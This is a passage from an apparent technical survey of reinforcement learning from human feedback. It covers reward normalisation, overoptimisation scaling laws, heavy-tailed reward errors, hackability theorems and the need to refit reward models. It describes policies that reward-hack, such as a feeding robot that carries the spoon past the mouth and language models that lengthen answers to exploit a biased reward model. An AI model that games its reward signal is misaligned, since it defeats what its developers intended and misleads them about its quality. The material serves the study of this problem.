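They also found that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the rewards, so they renormalised the reward model every 100,000 steps. This gave its outputs over all the clips in the comparison database a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, which they chose by experiment. Suppose three clips have rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and a refit changes these to 12.0, 11.2 and 10.4. The new rewards are double the old ones plus 10. After normalisation both sets become 0.061, 0 and −0.061, so the refit doesn't change the rewards the agent receives. PEBBLE limits the problem more crudely, by squashing the output of each reward network into the range from −1 to 1.

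Normalisation also introduces a small instability. As the agent improves, the database fills with better clips and the average rises. Behaviour that once scored above zero can later score below it, even if the network's raw output for it has not changed. In a continuing task, this shift does not affect the ranking of actions, but it matters when the agent can end an episode early, because a positive reward per step encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, so that each game became continuous play.

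The spread of rewards can also change for reasons unrelated to refitting. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), an agent chooses experiments on a causal system and is rewarded for what each one adds to a model of that system. The reward shrinks about 500-fold during training because there is less left to learn. A value function would have to track this decline, even though the ranking of candidate experiments barely changes, with a rank correlation above 0.85 between neighbouring episodes. The researchers therefore use direct preference optimization to train the policy on which candidate did better, a comparison that does not change when all the rewards are multiplied by a constant.

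Language-model training now often builds this protection into the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores them all. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If a refit turns every score $r_i$ into $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive, the numerator becomes $a\,(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))$ and the denominator becomes $a\,\mathrm{std}(r)$. The constants cancel. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the refit triples the scores and adds 10, they become 16, 13, 13 and 10, with the same advantages as before.

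Normalising within a group is better than normalising over a mixed batch. People compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to a constant, and a refit may raise the scores for one prompt and lower them for another. Subtracting the group's mean removes these shifts. GRPO also has no critic, so there are no old value estimates to correct. Without normalisation, doubling the scores shifts the balance between reward and the KL penalty, changing the best policy exactly as halving $\beta$ would. GRPO applies its KL penalty separately from the normalised scores, so a change of scale has no effect on its updates.

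The method can amplify noise when the scores in a group are nearly equal. Scores of 1.001, 1.000, 1.000 and 0.999 produce exactly the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. If differences that small are mostly noise in the reward model, each refit can reverse them, and the policy will receive a full-sized update in a new direction each time.

Normalising rewards cannot remove the effect of a refit that changes which behaviour scores higher. Many such changes are corrections that the agent should respond to, but others are accidents of training. *FLoRA* (2025) examines what happens when developers adapt an existing reward model to new preferences. On a simulated task in which a robot closes a drawer, the model lost much of the original reward after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper proposes adapting the model through a small, low-rank set of parameters, which limits how much of the old reward it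 can lose. PEBBLE and the method of Christiano and colleagues already have some protection because they refit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. For developers who fine-tune only on the latest batch, it makes sense to prevent accidental changes in the reward model before looking for a learning algorithm that can withstand them.

### Do policy-gradient methods cope better?

Christiano and colleagues support their preference for policy gradients with one precedent, generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. In that method, a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The reward keeps changing because the classifier keeps learning. The precedent shows that policy gradients can succeed with a changing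 reward, but not that value-based methods would fail.

Ibarz and colleagues made an early comparison between the scores of their DQN agent, trained without demonstrations, and those Christiano and colleagues had reported for an actor-critic policy-gradient method.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | Actor-critic, 5,500 labels | Actor-critic, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
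| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither method is better overall. DQN is far ahead on Enduro and better on Breakout, while the actor-critic is far ahead on Beamrider. On Q*bert, which method is better depends on the number of labels. Some of these differences must be noise, since DQN did worse on both Beamrider and Q*bert with twice as many labels. Ibarz and colleagues reasonably conclude that learning from a reward model works about equally well with two very different algorithms.

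The table is less useful for judging how well each algorithm copes with a changing reward. The set-ups differed in other ways, and only Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models. More importantly, there are no scores for the same two agents on a fixed reward, so an actor-critic that scores zero on Enduro may just be bad at the game. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of change more directly, but only with their value-based agent. They found that agents trained from scratch on a frozen copy of the finished reward model did no better than agents that had trained while it was changing.

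The PEBBLE experiments supply the missing baseline by also training each algorithm on the true reward. Lee and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on three walking and running tasks. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE, which uses SAC, matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, their PPO version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons. Learning the reward therefore reduced performance less for SAC, the supposedly fragile algorithm, than for PPO, the supposedly robust one.

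However, PEBBLE also had its exploration phase and a different way of choosing comparisons. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved it on two of the three tasks. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) removed both differences by giving the two methods the same kind of exploration phase and the same rule for choosing comparisons. They also tuned each method's settings separately for every task. They used two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with six simulated judges, including one that made mistakes 10% of the time and one that gave more weight to the end of a clip. Over ten runs per condition, PEBBLE did better than the PPO version in most cases, with the largest margins on the robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE also did better in later measurements. In one set of results for a running task in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based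 Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), PEBBLE reached 0.87 of the return available from the true reward with an error-free judge, compared with 0.71 for the PPO version, though its results varied more, with a reported spread of 0.18 against 0.06.

The appendix to *B-Pref* still describes PPO as the more robust algorithm under a changing reward and SAC as not robust. The benchmark's results do not contradict this, because relabelling had already removed SAC's main weakness, but they do show that PPO's robustness mattered less than SAC's ability to reuse experience.

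The PPO version may also not have been at its best. Lee and colleagues list an entropy bonus of zero for PPO in both studies, although Christiano and colleagues had singled out the entropy bonus as the setting to adjust for a changing reward. SAC had entropy in its objective throughout. Zero may have been the best value for PPO on these tasks, given the tuning in *B-Pref*, but some of the gap between the two methods could still come from exploration. Neither study separates the effect of exploration from that of reusing experience.

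An algorithm's response to a new reward model depends on whether it reuses old rewards, how far its targets depend on its own earlier estimates, and how much randomness it retains. These properties matter more than whether it is called "policy-gradient" or "value-based", since SAC trains an explicit policy as well as a $Q$-function, and PPO relies on a critic. An off-policy learner that can recompute its stored rewards can avoid training on outdated ones, and evidence from simulated robots suggests that it is the better choice where interaction data are hard to collect.

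The old warning still applies where a learner cannot recompute stored rewards. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes teams of agents that receive a small guidance reward in addition to the task reward. A language model sets the weights in the guidance reward and reissues them during training. The off-policy learners store only the computed reward, not the quantities needed to recalculate it, so they cannot relabel it.

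The extra reward has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a score for each state. While $\Phi$ stays fixed, the score the agent gains on entering a state cancels the score it loses on leaving, so the total depends only on where the episode starts and ends. The extra reward therefore cannot change which policy is best. If the language model replaces $\Phi_1$ with $\Phi_2$ while the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, an amount $\gamma^t\big(\Phi_1(s) - \Phi_2(s)\big)$ does not cancel. This remainder depends on the agent's state at the time of the change, and many such remainders can pull the policy away from the best one for the task.

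The extra reward was only about 5% of the size of the main one, yet the researchers found that the value estimates became unstable. They attribute this to the changes in the reward, arguing that a signal this small could not have overwhelmed the task. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and they studied weights chosen by a language model, not a network fitted to human judgements. Their result still suggests that developers should not judge the danger of an update by the size of the reward it affects, particularly if their buffer stores only the final number.

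## Why does optimising an approximate reward hard make behaviour worse?

A learning algorithm that adapts perfectly to every refit of the reward model still trains on an approximate reward. If the reward model's errors are purely random, the policy still improves, but more slowly and by less than the reward model predicts. Behaviour gets worse only when the errors are of a more specific kind.

### Random error disappoints but does not reverse progress

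Suppose the true scores of a policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model gives each response a proxy score, which is the true score plus an independent error with the same distribution. The policy writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is best-of-$n$ sampling, which optimises against a reward model without training the policy.

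The best of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The proxy scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's proxy score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. True quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, and the winner's true score averages only about 1.77.

| Responses sampled | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true score |
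|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The shortfall grows with every row, but so does the true score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues prove the general rule. If both means are zero, the expected true score of a response with proxy score $x$ is

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

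If the error variance were three times the true variance, a quarter of the proxy reward would be true reward on average. This fraction is never negative, so more proxy reward always means more true reward on average. The rule holds exactly when the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, and approximately when the error stays within a very narrow range. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the errors broke these assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall.

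A developer who knew both variances could remove the disappointment by halving every proxy score, which would make each one the best available estimate of the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* generalises this point. Suppose the reward model's score for each response equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons collected. Then any policy chosen using those comparisons earns, on average, exactly what the reward model predicts, and optimising the score harder cannot lower the expected true reward. If the comparisons contained no information about a response, such a model would give it an average score. A neural network instead extrapolates from whatever patterns it has fitted, and may give the same response a very high score.

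### Patterns that hold only in the training data

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how such extrapolation affects simulated robots. They used three tasks with a known true reward: moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated varied behaviour by adding noise to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons. The reward models trained on these labels were highly accurate on held-out comparisons. They then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true reward, averaging over three runs of each.

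| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

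In the last two rows, the successful policies scored lower on the learned reward than the failing ones on all three tasks. The fault was therefore in the reward models, which rated the bad behaviour above the good. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour, the successful policies would have scored higher.

On the feeding task, the spoon in the training data almost always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. In a made-up example, spoons 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth and 20 cm behind it would score −10, 0 and −20 by distance, but −10, 0 and +20 by signed difference. The two measures agree in front of the face, so no test on similar data could distinguish them, but the policy learned to carry the spoon past the mouth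 and behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues found that the reaching robot folded its arm and spun partly because of distractor features, which are inputs such as joint angles and angular velocities that were correlated with the true reward but not part of it. Removing them improved the policy drastically but raised the reward model's test accuracy only slightly. On this task, performance worsened almost in proportion to the number of distractors. In other experiments, reward models with more than 99% test accuracy sometimes still produced poor policies.

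These reward models had hand-chosen numerical inputs and learned from comparisons collected once, before policy training, so the results do not show how often a large language model would be misled by a comparable false pattern. But any learned reward has the same basic problem, and some arithmetic shows how large it can get.

Let $\delta$ be the reward model's average absolute error over its data, and let $q$ be the probability of a particular response in those data. The error on that response can be at most $\delta/q$. With an average error of 0.01, a response that makes up 5% of the data has an error of at most 0.2. For a response that occurs once in a million, the bound is 10,000, which is too large to be useful. A low average error therefore guarantees a good optimised policy only if every response the policy might come to favour is common enough in the data, relative to that error.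 For any fixed average error above zero, there are data in which some bad response is so rare that the reward model can rate it as excellent without exceeding that average error. A language model can write so many different responses that nearly all of them have a probability close to zero.

### Rare but enormous errors

True reward can also decline when errors are unrelated to the training data or to any feature of the response. In a variant of the first example, the reward model scores each response correctly with probability 0.999 and otherwise adds a random bonus between 100 and 1,000. The response it ranks highest out of 10 has an average true score of about 1.5, since these glitches are rare. With 100 responses, the average rises to about 2.3. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one glitch, and a glitched response always wins regardless of its quality, so the average drops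 to about 1.2. With 10,000, the winner is almost certainly a glitched response. Selection then favours the largest bonus, so the winner's average true score is near 0, no better than that of a response picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse this effect mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows; their proof uses a slightly stronger definition. They prove that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected quality of responses with a proxy score above a threshold $t$ returns to the average for unselected responses, rather than to a lower level, as $t$ rises.

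A limit on KL divergence does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the reference policy's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. A new policy could behave like the reference policy except that 0.1% of the time it gives a response with a reward above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to its average reward. The reference policy gives such responses with probability $10^{-8}$, so the divergence is about $0.001 \times \ln(0.001/10^{-8})$, or roughly 0.01 nats. Giving responses with rewards above 1,000,000 just 0.001% of the time would add at least as much, with a divergence below 0.0002 nats. With a light tail that shrinks like $e^{-x}$, the same gain would require about 10 nats, however high the rewards of the rare responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails a policy can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. By contrast, if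 quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty lets true reward rise without bound.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

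Rare errors of unlimited size therefore probably don't explain the declines that experimenters have measured with ordinary reward models. Errors that depend on the kind of response, like those on the feeding task, fit the declines better. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem assumes that error is independent of quality, but they think this assumption fails in practice.

### Measuring the decline

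To measure how far a policy can move before true reward begins to fall, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, and the researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing. Because the labels contained no random mistakes, the proxies' errors came from their limited size and data.

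They optimised policies against each frozen proxy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. They measured the distance from the initial policy as

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

For best-of-$n$ the divergence has a formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 nats for $n = 100$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. They set the gold score of the initial policy to zero and fitted a curve for each method:

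$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both curves $\alpha$ governs the initial gain and $\beta$ the losses that accumulate with distance. The coefficients differ between the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the curve predicted the new scores well. For reinforcement learning, they tried several forms and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best. This second curve cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

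Each curve has a peak where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

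Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold score under best-of-$n$ then peaks at 1.25, where $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats of divergence. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples the score is still 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Best-of-$n$ is therefore fairly safe in practice, because its divergence grows so slowly with the number of samples.

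For reinforcement learning, with the also invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or 20 nats. If training continues to 80 nats, the score falls to 1.11, and at 148 nats the whole gain is gone. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats, because $\beta$ appears in the exponent. A small error in estimating $\beta$ therefore greatly changes the estimate of when to stop training.

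With the amount of data held constant, larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$ under both methods. The best-of-$n$ value of $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size, roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, so a larger reward model brought no extra gain at first but delayed and softened the decline.

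More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

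They link $\alpha$ to the harmless loss from random noise and attribute most of $\beta$ to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, they suggest that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and a policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. This interpretation of the curves fits the effect of size on $\beta$, but they did not test it by varying unfamiliarity and noise separately.

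KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same gain, since many changes to a policy add divergence without affecting its reward. A rule such as "stop at 10 nats" would therefore allow less optimisation under PPO than under best-of-$n$. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although PPO peaked at a slightly higher gold score.

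The averages also hide erratic behaviour on individual prompts. One prompt was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of only 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model gave this wrong answer a higher score than the right one, so a falling gold score is only indirect evidence of what people would think.

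### The same curve with human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied models that summarise Reddit posts, provides more direct evidence. The researchers used PPO to train several policies against one reward model, changing the KL coefficient to vary the amount of optimisation. People then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, and the policies with the highest scores were among those people liked least.

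This result rules out overoptimisation being just a quirk of comparing two neural networks. But it comes from a single task and an early version of the reward model, and the most heavily optimised policies went very far, to a KL divergence of 250. The study's later reward models predicted human judgement fairly well. On news summaries, which it had not trained on, the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with people 66.5% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

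The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. The researchers had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, the model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Strong optimisation is likely to make a policy exploit a bias like this.

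The usefulness of a measure can also depend on which policy wrote the texts. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from policies that had only imitated human writing. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

Developers can look for the same divergence without collecting new judgements. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes how Bai and colleagues (2022) divided a set of preferences in two and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The method catches errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons,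 but it misses errors that both reward models share, such as a bias towards length.

### Almost any proxy can mislead in principle

Could developers build a reward model that is imperfect but safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this question precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

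$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward, and an unhackable pair otherwise.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that remains.

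Unhackable proxies no longer exist once policies can choose actions at random. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0.4 and 0, which ranks them correctly. One policy always takes the middle action. Another takes the best action 45% of the time and the worst action otherwise. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 0.40 to 0.45 but lowers the true reward from 0.50 to 0.45.

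Skalse and colleagues prove a result for any finite environment whose rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the set of policies includes some policy together with all small variations on it, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. This is because expected return is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Unless one reward's weights are in effect a rescaled copy of the other's, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains small variations. By contrast, useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies if at least two of them behave differently.

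The theorem shows that nearly every learned reward is hackable, so hackability is a poor test for telling good reward models from bad. In the three-action example, a policy fully trained on the proxy would choose the best action. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking, and that their definition is probably too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more forgivingly. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, a language model whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above its starting value is overoptimised but not reward hacking. With the invented coefficients for reinforcement learning above, overoptimisation begins at 20 nats and reward hacking at 148. The earlier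 point matters more to a developer deciding when to stop training.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which it agrees with people. The robot experiments showed that an accurate model can produce terrible behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate model can also change behaviour very little.

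Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while policy-gradient training also depends on how much higher. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy tends to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

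Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 has a variance of 0.000025, and one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16. Both models rank the responses the same way, but the minimum training time is about 19 times as long with the first. Multiplying all the first model's scores by a constant would remove this difference, so Razin and colleagues normalise scores before comparing models. A difference remains after normalisation when a reward model separates unusual responses well but scores the policy's typical responses almost alike.

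They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This second theorem applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and both theorems assume exact gradients. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, when the proxy had higher variance.

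Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one language model may train another very slowly. This also complicates comparisons of overoptimisation, because a policy that shows no decline after a fixed number of steps may have a more reliable reward model or may just have changed little.

Accuracy has proved just as unreliable in predicting policy performance for generative reward models. These are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in recent work, reasoning models consistently beat answer-only models on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when policies were trained on their judgements. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) lists several earlier evaluations that also distinguish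 accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the resulting policy.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the policy itself implies a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

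$\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards match the comparisons. One might hope that this would prevent overoptimisation, since there is no separate score to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven constraint strengths $\beta$. GPT-4 judged how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies with the loosest constraints did best after seeing only a quarter of the data,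 then got worse over the rest of the single pass.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as closely. The data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't establish the exact form of the curve, and predictions far beyond the measured range would depend heavily on which form one chose.

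Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the policies were simply writing longer summaries. Smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward had no discernible relationship with the win rate, so it did not help to identify the good policies.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest declined much less, and with IPO hardly at all. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained on the same reward model. The larger policy gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The two findings are compatible if overoptimisation depends on the reward model's capacity rather than the policy's.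 In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

### Results on newer and larger models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the gold-model design with recent models. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached before any decline.

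Their theory gives an upper limit on the improvement in true reward. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

When divergence is small, the gain grows at most with $\sqrt{K}$, like $d$ in the earlier curves. Beyond a divergence of about $\ln(pM)$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. Adding data therefore helps only slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by only 37%, and each doubling of the data would justify about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

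The measured peaks grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, closely matching the prediction. This form explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 97% for the largest, though $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The pattern also held when random mistakes changed a third of the labels. The benefit of more data therefore diminishes steeply on current models too, but the fits cover only the peak's height, not how steep the fall is beyond it. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policies, so their divergence budget does not carry over directly to PPO, which uses up divergence much faster.

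The rise and fall has appeared with several kinds of optimisation, on models from different developers. But the coefficients that Gao and colleagues measured for PPO still come from GPT-3-era models, and of the language-model experiments described here, only the 2020 summarisation study asked people to judge policies at increasing levels of optimisation. The evidence on policy size is especially limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an October preprint, still cites a comparison of just two sizes for the finding that larger policies overoptimise no more than smaller ones. KL penalties and combinations of several reward models, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), are meant to limit the damage from a frozen reward model, while new comparisons can correct the reward model itself.

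## Why must the reward model be updated while the agent learns?

A reward model is most reliable on the kind of behaviour people compared, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour. Suppose the true quality of an answer of $x$ hundred words is $4x - x^2$, which peaks at 200 words. The first policy writes answers of about 100 words, so people compare answers of about that length and tend to prefer the longer one. A linear reward model trained on these comparisons predicts that quality rises by 2 for every extra hundred words. Its errors are no larger than 0.04 between 80 and 120 words. But if a policy trains on this frozen model until its answers reach 400 words, the model scores them at 9, although their true quality is 0.

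People comparing answers of about 400 words would clearly prefer the shorter ones, which would expose the error at once. Nobody made those comparisons at the start because the first policy almost never produced answers that long. Developers can find out where the reward model is wrong only after training has changed the policy, and they then have to correct those errors before they can safely train the policy further.

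In RLHF, the policy therefore causes the learned reward to change, and this can happen even when people's preferences stay the same. A program that recommends clothes also faces a changing reward, but fashions would shift whatever it recommended. If the RLHF policy stopped changing, new comparisons would cover familiar behaviour, and the refitted reward models would soon differ only by noise. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar contrast with earlier research on changing rewards, which often allows arbitrary changes but limits their number or total size. Changes that respond to the policy have more structure, so researchers can study whether they eventually stop.

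### Two optimisations that depend on each other

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the reward model and $\pi_\phi$ the best policy for the reward they define. The inner problem is to find $\pi_\phi$. The outer problem is to choose $\phi$ to minimise

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{A,B \sim \pi_\phi}\big[-\mu_A \ln \hat P_\phi(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln \hat P_\phi(B \succ A)\big].$$

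This is the usual cross-entropy loss, except that clips A and B come from the policy trained with the reward model. Changing $\phi$ therefore changes the reward model's predictions and, through the policy, the clips. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that ordinary retraining optimises the wrong objective because it treats the clips as fixed and adjusts only the predictions.

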